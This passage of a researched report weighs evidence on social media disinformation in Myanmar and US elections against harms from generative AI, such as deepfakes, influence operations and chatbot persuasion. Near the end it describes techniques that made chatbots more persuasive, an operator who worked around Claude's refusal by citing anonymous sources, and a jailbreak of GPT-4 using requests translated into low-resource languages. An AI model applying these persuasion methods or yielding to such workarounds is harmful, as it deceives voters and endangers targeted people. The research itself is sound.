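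The German findings are more relevant to the Mandalay riots than to the 2017 violence in northern Rakhine. The attackers in Mandalay, like those in Germany, included ordinary people who may have acted on impulse after reading a post, whereas soldiers carried out an organised operation in Rakhine. Facebook could have contributed to both, but we can't infer from a study of arson by German civilians how much propaganda influences an army's decisions.

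### What the warnings establish

The best-supported criticism of Facebook's conduct in Myanmar is that it failed to act on warnings. Activists told the company about the danger in person, a riot in 2014 confirmed it, and the company later conceded that it had done too little. Saying that Facebook ignored the warnings is a slight exaggeration, since it hired a few moderators and supported the peace campaign. But four Burmese-speaking moderators were plainly too few for more than 7 million users, and the company then helped the number of users double.

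This claim doesn't depend on whether Facebook changed attitudes or on how much the army needed it. A company that receives credible warnings of mass violence should act on them even if it isn't sure its product will make a difference. For the same reason, Facebook's failure doesn't show that better moderation would have saved the Rohingya. Better moderation might well have prevented some of the mob violence, which false posts could set off within hours, and it would have exposed the army's hidden pages sooner. But an army that had planned to expel the Rohingya could still have gone ahead.

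Two women who survived the violence in Myanmar sued Meta in an American court, alleging that its algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that they asked a federal appeals court for a rehearing before all its judges, and that Meta opposed the request. The two sides disagree about how to interpret Section 230. If Meta wins on that point, the court may never examine what the company's software did in Myanmar.

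### Moderation in Myanmar today

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tests how well Facebook now applies what it learned in earlier years. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the organisation found 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Most of the posts mocked people's identity or accused a whole group of being criminals or terrorists, and very few openly called for violence.

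The researchers waited a month to see whether each post would disappear. They then used ordinary accounts with no visible link to the organisation to report the posts that remained, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| First month, with no action by the researchers | 132 | 100 |
| After the researchers reported the remaining posts | 3 | 97 |
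| After they appealed against rejections | 13 | 84 |

Facebook's ordinary moderation may have caught as many as 57% of the posts within a month. The true figure is probably lower, because some users may have deleted their own posts, and Facebook shows the same notice whether it removes a post or the user deletes it. Reporting achieved very little, as Facebook accepted 3% of the reports and 15% of the appeals. Of the original posts, 36% stayed online.

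The reports were a hard test of Facebook's moderation because they only covered posts that had already stayed up for a month. Facebook may respond better to a report made on the first day. But it rejected most reports after exactly 96 or 120 hours, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook automatically rejected some of them when they reached a deadline, but it could not confirm this.

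The sample has limits too. The researchers found posts through keyword searches, recommendations and tips from other organisations, so the results do not show how common hate speech is on Facebook. They also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the figures, so the test provides little evidence of how Facebook handles direct calls for violence. They wanted to measure whether the recommender system still amplifies hatred, but gave up because the platforms disclose too little data. However, when they searched for terms related to minorities from new accounts set up for the research, those accounts quickly started to receive hateful recommendations.

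These posts still matter outside Myanmar. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a campaign of AI-generated videos that preceded a petrol bomb attack on Rohingya refugees in Malaysia.

Facebook is clearly better prepared than it was in 2014, but it has recently cut back its efforts worldwide. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and very serious content, to make fewer mistakes. Between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, its removals of posts for violence and incitement fell by 88%, from 11.5 million to 1.4 million. Removals for hateful conduct fell by about 80%. Some of the posts it used to remove were no doubt harmless. Human Rights Myanmar could not establish that the new policy caused the failures it recorded. Facebook publishes these figures only worldwide, so people outside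 the company cannot tell how much protection Myanmar has lost.

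## What the evidence shows about disinformation on social media

Researchers have tested claims about elections more directly than claims about Myanmar. In the United States, they have linked voters' survey answers to the posts those voters could see and have run several experiments that changed people's feeds.

### The Russian campaign of 2016

The Internet Research Agency's staff ran accounts that impersonated ordinary Americans. Researchers and government investigators broadly agree that the staff wanted to sow discord and to help Donald Trump, either by winning people over or by persuading Bernie Sanders supporters, disappointed that he had lost the Democratic nomination to Hillary Clinton, to stay at home or vote for a third party.

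Facebook estimated that 126 million people could have seen the agency's content over two years. Twitter reported 288 million views in the two and a half months around the election, but one person can account for many views. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) provides a number more comparable to Facebook's. It estimated that 63% of the 51 million American adults on Twitter, or about 32 million people, could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the election.

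Eady and colleagues also examined whether the posts had any effect. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers listed the accounts each person followed, collected 1.2 billion posts from them, and identified those that came from accounts Twitter had attributed to the agency. Most had arrived as retweets by ordinary users. The method counts posts a person could have seen, including any they scrolled past.

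One percent of the respondents accounted for 70% of these potential sightings, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' timelines contained an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians, though the typical respondent had none from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats and independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Trump.

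Respondents with more Russian posts in their timelines did not change their opinions on eight policy issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, any differently from other people. They also did not come to see the candidates as further apart. The best estimate of the posts' effect on votes was a 0.18 percentage point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% range from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise.

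The agency's tweets are unlikely to have decided the election, even if their effect was at the top of that range. The range applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of adults. If 0.78% of them had switched from Clinton to Trump, with each switch changing the margin by two votes, the margin across all voters would have moved by about 0.33 points. Trump won Michigan by about 0.23 points, Pennsylvania by about 0.72 and Wisconsin by 0.77. If Twitter users in those states resembled the sample, the shift would have changed the result only in Michigan, and Clinton would still have lost the presidency.

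The study was observational, and the agency presumably aimed its posts at people it thought it could influence. The study also covers neither the hacking of political opponents nor Facebook, which had about 3.5 times as many American users. Nobody has comparable evidence about how the agency's Facebook posts affected voters in 2016.

*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's records of what people viewed to study 49 networks of accounts that hid who ran them during the 2020 election. The networks reached about 37 million, or 15%, of adult Facebook users in the United States, but three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached. One of the three had political aims, and the other two apparently used politics to attract clicks and make money. Their posts spread largely because ordinary users reshared them.

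Among study participants who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up on average 0.3% of the political content they viewed. The reach figure of 37 million can mislead because it includes anyone who saw even one such post in eight months. Appel and colleagues could count only networks that Meta had caught, and they did not measure whether the material changed anyone's mind.

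### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through the interface that let outside programmers build apps for the platform. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, created a personality quiz app called thisisyourdigitallife. About 300,000 people used it and agreed to share their data. The interface also gave the app data about their friends, unless a friend had blocked this in the privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 for every person who used it.

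The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), described what happened next in a letter to Parliament. Facebook reduced apps' access to friends' data in April 2014 but gave existing apps a grace period. It then rejected Kogan's request for extended access but left his app running. In June Kogan's company signed a contract to sell data to SCL Elections, which traded as Cambridge Analytica. SCL eventually received data on about 30 million American voters and matched it by name, date of birth and location with electoral rolls and consumer data it already held. It used the combined data to predict people's personalities and political leanings, and to find groups of similar people who might respond to the same advertisements.

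SCL's methods were more ordinary than its marketing suggested. It claimed to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Most of the analysis used free, widely available software. The predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data SCL had not used to build its models, and some of its staff doubted the predictions. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not trace particular data to particular advertisements. It concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because the data SCL received was about American voters.

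The investigation had gaps. Several senior figures refused interviews, and some seized devices were damaged or encrypted. A former member of the parliamentary committee complained in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was too narrow and left out a report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting. The ICO's findings therefore weaken the claim that Cambridge Analytica swung an election but do not rule it out.

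Opponents of open access cite the Cambridge Analytica affair because Facebook could not get the data back. The UK Information Commissioner's Office found data in personal email accounts and on various servers. It also found evidence that people at two universities and another company had received some of it. Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL certified in 2017 that it had deleted everything, but its staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked. A developer that publishes a model's weights likewise cannot get back the copies others have made.

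Advocates of open access can cite the same findings. If a campaign could buy most of the data and download the software, the Facebook data may have added little to its power to persuade. Advocates can also object that tighter controls shut out researchers as well as political consultants. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) notes that X and Reddit have become less transparent, and that Facebook had not updated an important research dataset since 2022.

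The Cambridge Analytica affair is stronger evidence that careless access harms privacy than that it affects elections. It also shows that hosted access carries risks, because Aleksandr Kogan's app collected the data through an interface that Facebook controlled. Facebook could have cut off the app when it refused Kogan's request for broader access to user data, but it couldn't recover what the app had already collected.

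### Experiments during the 2020 election

Before the 2020 election, Meta agreed to let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with users who consented. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

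The researchers tried five changes:

- Some users got a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, in place of the one that the recommender system arranged. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that they spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, but less uncivil language on Facebook.
- Other Facebook users stopped seeing posts that people had reshared. The researchers recruited from 193,880 users who had agreed to take part. Removing reshares reduced the amount of political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources.
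- For 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers cut posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.
- In an experiment on both platforms that included 25,925 Instagram users, the researchers removed political advertisements for six weeks. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.
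- Finally, the researchers paid people to leave a platform altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay away for one week.

The chronological feed and the removal of reshares also had no detectable effect on polarisation. The results for people who left are the most informative, because a person who is not on Facebook sees none of its disinformation, whoever wrote it. Leaving either platform had almost no effect on dislike of the other party, trust in the election result, opinions of the candidates, or turnout, though people who left took less part in politics online. Those who left Facebook may have believed fewer false stories, but they also seemed to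 know less about the news overall.

One possible exception is that leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of proof that Allcott and colleagues had set in advance. With so many outcomes tested, a few will look significant by chance, so the result justifies repeating the experiment but does not establish an effect.

### Facebook's emergency changes

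During the chronological-feed experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ordinary feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. The published study did not mention them. Bagchi and colleagues raised the omission in a letter to *Science* in September 2024, because the study had compared the chronological feed with this altered feed.

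Using another Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views fell by about 24% after the election. In the experiment, the ordinary feed had contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which seemed to show that Facebook's recommender system protected people from it. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary feed without them would have contained only about 22% less. This suggests that the emergency changes could explain nearly half the difference, but the calculation is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not cover the whole experiment.

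*Science* saw no need for a correction, and Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The dispute casts little doubt on the experiment in which people left Facebook, because Meta restored their accounts on 4 November, the day after the election, and Bagchi and colleagues say the fall in untrustworthy news began on election day. But the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect. A company that knows researchers are studying its feed could improve it for a few months, and outsiders might never find out.

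### Newer experiments on X and other platforms

Researchers have since found ways to run experiments without a platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more for others.

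Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate this to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They did not establish how long the effect lasted, and the changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had disappeared by the final survey.

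In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. For up to six months, 9,386 people saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which made changes such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had only a very small effect, 0.03 standard deviations, on the study's main index of polarisation, and no effect on news knowledge or support for political violence. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their normal feeds on their phones.

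*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most important new result for interpreting the Meta experiments. In the summer of 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 X users to either its recommender system or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among previous users of the chronological feed, those who switched to the recommender system became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. But people who switched from the recommender system to the chronological feed did not change their views.

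Gauthier and colleagues think the recommender system has lasting effects because it introduces people to new accounts. Participants who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would remain in their feeds if they switched back. The Meta experiment only turned the recommender system off, and it may have found no effect because its participants had already chosen whom to follow.

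This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before, and people who reject the default may react differently to what they see. The effects also depend on X's system, which promoted conservative posts and showed people 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Even this experiment found no change in which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

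In an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds during the 2024 campaign. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), a feed that favoured posts with high engagement amplified toxic political content. A version that gave less weight to the most extreme users reduced exposure to it without spoiling people's experience.

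These experiments add more to what is known about recommender systems than about disinformation. They show that the choice of posts in a feed can affect people's feelings and opinions, an effect the Meta experiments did not detect. But the posts were mostly hostile or partisan, and many came from real people expressing sincere opinions. None of the experiments tested whether a covert campaign of false posts changes votes.

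### What a small average leaves open

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a campaign raised support for Trump by 20 percentage points among the 1% of users who saw most of its posts, and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.2 points. In a sample as large as Eady and colleagues', that 1% would be 15 people, too few to detect even an effect this large with any confidence. Missing such an effect matters more for violence, which a few people can carry out, than for elections.

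Small effects can still change a close election if they reach enough people. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports an experiment that sent 61 million Facebook users a message encouraging them to vote in the 2010 congressional elections. The message brought out about 60,000 extra voters directly, or 0.1% of those who received it, and another 280,000 indirectly, through their friends. The experiment with deactivated Facebook accounts could not have detected a direct effect that small. If 70% of participants voted, a simple comparison of its two groups would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Allcott and colleagues' statistical adjustments would narrow this margin, but not to 0.1 points.

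The 2010 result is better evidence of Facebook's power than of the Internet Research Agency's, though. Facebook could show a message to tens of millions of people at once, while the agency relied mostly on other users to share its posts. A company that wanted to influence an election could also show such a message only in certain districts or to supporters of one party.

A campaign can also damage trust without changing a vote. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which may have made them readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Experiments that deactivate people's accounts cannot test this, because participants would still hear about Russian interference from television and newspapers. If the suggestion is right, people who exaggerate the power of disinformation add to the harm.

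The experiments also reveal little about change over many years. They altered some people's feeds and left the rest unchanged. If a platform changed every feed, politicians and journalists might adapt what they wrote, and people who had never joined would notice the difference. Nobody has tested this, but Stray and colleagues reasonably expect that their alternative feeds would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people would have a reason to write different posts.

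### Which version of the precedent holds up

The popular account of the social media precedent, that Russian accounts and Cambridge Analytica's advertisements decided the 2016 election, has little support. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it a misperception that the average person sees a lot of false or inflammatory content. Findings on both the 2016 and 2020 campaigns support them. They also reject the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for people seeing such content. This second conclusion is less secure, given the dispute over Facebook's emergency changes and the newer results from Bluesky.

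The evidence better supports a narrower version of the claim. A company that selects what millions of people read can shift some of their opinions, at least on X, and can change its selection without telling anyone. It can also permanently lose control of their personal data by carelessly giving outsiders access. These are reasons to examine how a company runs a service and whom it gives data to. They give much less reason to withhold a model for its ability to write false posts, since the Russian agency was not short of posts in 2016 and mostly reached people who already agreed with it.

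## Which harms followed the release of generative AI

ChatGPT has been publicly available since November 2022, long enough to compare predictions based on the history of social media with what happened. Most of the predictions concerned elections and ethnic violence. People expected AI to produce far more disinformation than the Internet Research Agency had, and to spread incitement in places where companies had few staff who knew the language.

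### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls stood out partly because nobody repeated the tactic. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that a New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine.

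For the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, using a list compiled by the magazine WIRED. Half were not deceptive. For the deceptive half, they estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that demand for false stories matters more than supply. Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, because people often share political material to show which side they are on.

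Two of the biggest false stories before the 2024 US election were that immigrants were eating people's pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven either story.

The list of 78 includes only uses that somebody noticed and reported, so a false story written by a chatbot and passed around in private messages would not appear on it. It also doesn't measure how much each fake affected the people who saw it. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people), thought they had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. The count is therefore good evidence that there was no flood of AI fakes in 2024, but weaker evidence that the known fakes did no harm.

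### The 2026 midterms

AI became much more common in American campaigns over the next two years. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements that sponsors generated or enhanced with AI, had found 33 by May 2026 and 164 by 4 September, when spending on them had reached just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In October the count reached 220, with more than $137 million spent, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thinks its figures are too low because AI is hard to detect.

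These sums count an advertisement even if AI only improved its pictures, so they don't measure deception. The average advertisement on the list cost about $620,000. Most of that presumably paid for showing it to voters, an expense that AI does little to change. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that distribution costs more than production.

In many of the advertisements, American groups attacked American candidates. PolitiFact described six that a group called Citizens for Sanity had posted about James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico says "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. Another group's advertisement shows Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that reads "Death to America".

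*Generative Propaganda* found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, because a fake that nobody could mistake for real carries less legal and reputational risk. The Russian campaign of 2016, by contrast, depended on hiding who was behind it. Xinhua reports, however, that much of the AI content in the midterms carried no disclosure.

The effect of AI-made political advertisements on votes is unknown. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect was "yet to be seen" and that no federal law regulates the use of AI in politics. The election results alone can't show this, because nobody knows how the same contests would have gone without the advertisements. The studies of the 2016 and 2020 campaigns give some reason to expect small effects.

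Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that several experts worry AI fakes could also make people doubt genuine recordings. For example, a candidate caught on video taking a bribe could claim that AI made the video. A voter who asks a chatbot to check may get little help. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. The chatbots did consistently reject false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. But in further tests in October, leading models would still make fake election images on request.

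Voters are also starting to get political information directly from AI. In a survey by a foundation for political consultants, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a contest on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary, according to Xinhua. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. The left-wing group Run for Something now offers a tool that tracks what language models write about candidates and recommends ways to change it. Neither the Russian campaign nor Cambridge Analytica foreshadowed this, though companies have long competed in a similar way to rank high in search results.

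### Influence operations

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have banned for using their models in covert campaigns. Both rate each campaign on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One covers material that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories cover wider exposure.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns from China, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake research institute. The table compares what some of these operators produced with how far it spread.

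| Operation | What the operators did with AI | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns about American data centres and tariffs (OpenAI) | Wrote comments and made cartoons, some in the name of invented Americans | Category One, with little or no engagement for most posts |
| French advertising agency's network (Anthropic) | Wrote or rewrote news for about 70 fake sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Category Two, with little engagement from real people |
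| Turkish company's platform for Malaysian elections (Anthropic) | Built software to run about 1,000 fake accounts and target voters in all 222 constituencies | Category Two, with no evidence that it reached real communities |
| Russian fake research institute (OpenAI) | Wrote social media posts promoting the institute | Low Category Three, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels |
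| One man's fake news operation in Bangladesh (Anthropic) | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category Three, on several channels but with no evidence of a wider audience |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Category Four, with daily broadcasts on an FM station |

Producing more material did not bring a larger audience. The French agency's network published nearly 9,000 articles that hardly anyone read. The operation in the Central African Republic, by contrast, already had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up in 2017. Anthropic found that state media such as radio and global television had the widest genuine reach.

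AI sometimes helps influence operations get into outlets that already have an audience, because its writing helps to fool editors. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories, which they tried to place with small and medium-sized news outlets worldwide. Ahmed reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy seemed so authentic that legitimate outlets published it. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged campaigns of this kind to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

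In other cases AI contributed little. The Russian fake research institute published articles under the names of real and supposed experts, and OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copies of other people's work, which people could already make for free without AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also notes that people who misuse its models usually combine them with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

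In several cases, people used generative AI to target elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik used Claude to help spread false claims about the country's president, Maia Sandu. Anthropic traced one piece of Claude's writing to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, though related stories ran in larger Russian outlets. Sandu's party kept its majority, so any effect the campaign had was too small to prevent that.

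AI companies can only report the misuse they detect. OpenAI learned of a large Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" because someone connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports about it. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI can't see what those models wrote. The campaigns it detects may also be less successful than those it misses, since careful operators are harder to find.

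The companies' interests may also bias their reports. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to data centres with China. It did acknowledge that concern about electricity prices was genuine and that the campaign had not shifted public opinion. Overall, the reports are good evidence that many people try to use AI for propaganda, and moderate evidence that most of them reach few people.

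### How persuasive chatbots are

Unlike a propagandist's post, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference conversation makes. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. They instructed the models to argue for one side, and the statements covered 707 issues. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

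The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's opinions by 11.8 points on average, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. A conversation with an earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by that same version. Between 36% and 42% of the earlier version's effect remained after a month.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

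- **Size.** Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.
- **Choosing the best reply.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9.
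- **Instructions.** Telling models to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them simply to be persuasive.
- **Personal information.** Giving models information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

The last result casts doubt on the lesson many people drew from Cambridge Analytica, that the danger comes from knowing each voter's personality. The Llama result matters more for release decisions. The small version has 8 billion weights and can run on a laptop, and with help from the second model it was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone can build such a system from downloaded weights, and refusals in hosted models can't stop them.

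Making the AI more persuasive also made it somewhat less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, mostly with an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% as accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

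The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Apparently people respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. If so, a developer could require accuracy without losing much persuasive power.

### Chatbots against experts

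*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

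| Persuader | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did only as well as debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

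A further experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21p, and the canvassers increased it by 7p.

These results make it harder to argue that a chatbot would only match a good canvasser in a written conversation. They don't directly refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving a few pence to charity isn't really acting against one's own interests.

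The effects faded, however. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Paid participants and real voters

In these experiments, the researchers paid people to talk about politics, and the typical conversation in the later study lasted 14 minutes. A voter who gets an unexpected campaign message, by contrast, can ignore it.

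If a campaign's chatbot contacts a million voters, 1% of them have a full conversation, and each of those 10,000 people moves by 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone contacted is 0.13 points. If the effect then fades as it did in the experiment, the average falls to about 0.02 points. These points measure agreement with a policy, and a person can change their mind about a policy without changing their vote. An opposing campaign's chatbot may also offset some of the shift.

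Both studies acknowledge this limit. The later one notes that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

The calculation is different for a company that runs a popular chatbot, because its users start the conversations and it needs no fake accounts or advertising budget to reach them. If the company secretly made its chatbot favour one party, and the one in five voters who planned to consult AI all moved by 12.9 points, the average shift among all voters would be 2.6 points. The actual shift would probably be far smaller, since most people looking up a candidate will read a short answer and leave. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to the suppliers of persuasive AI, who decide which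 positions their models will argue for. Outsiders have the same reason to examine a hosted chatbot as they do to examine a recommender system.

### Incitement and the language gap

The Myanmar precedent suggests that generative AI could inflame ethnic violence, especially where few of the developer's staff speak the language. Human Rights Myanmar's *Risks of creative AI in Myanmar* makes this argument about image and video generators. Incitement against the Rohingya was mostly text, but AI can now put the same message into pictures, religious songs or whole films, where people may not recognise it as propaganda. Local organisations and news outlets already struggle to counter false text.

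Human Rights Myanmar is warning about what could happen. The AI harms it documents in the country are different, such as the army's use of facial recognition to identify protesters. The closest case to the one it fears is the campaign of AI-generated videos that preceded the petrol bomb attack on Rohingya refugees in Malaysia. The timing makes a connection plausible, but the attackers might have acted without the videos.

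Anthropic's cases show that people try to use AI in this way. The operator in Bangladesh wanted "hot and aggressive" stories, simple enough for villagers, for livestreams aimed at people who could barely read. Iranian operatives prepared material against the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected those people, but the operation continued until Anthropic closed the account, which is possible only with hosted access.

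Facebook relied on moderators who could read Burmese, and it had far too few of them. An AI developer is less dependent on moderators because a model trained to refuse a request in English may also refuse it in Burmese, though this doesn't always work. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English but to 53% in Zulu. It gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests in at least one of four languages with little written material online.

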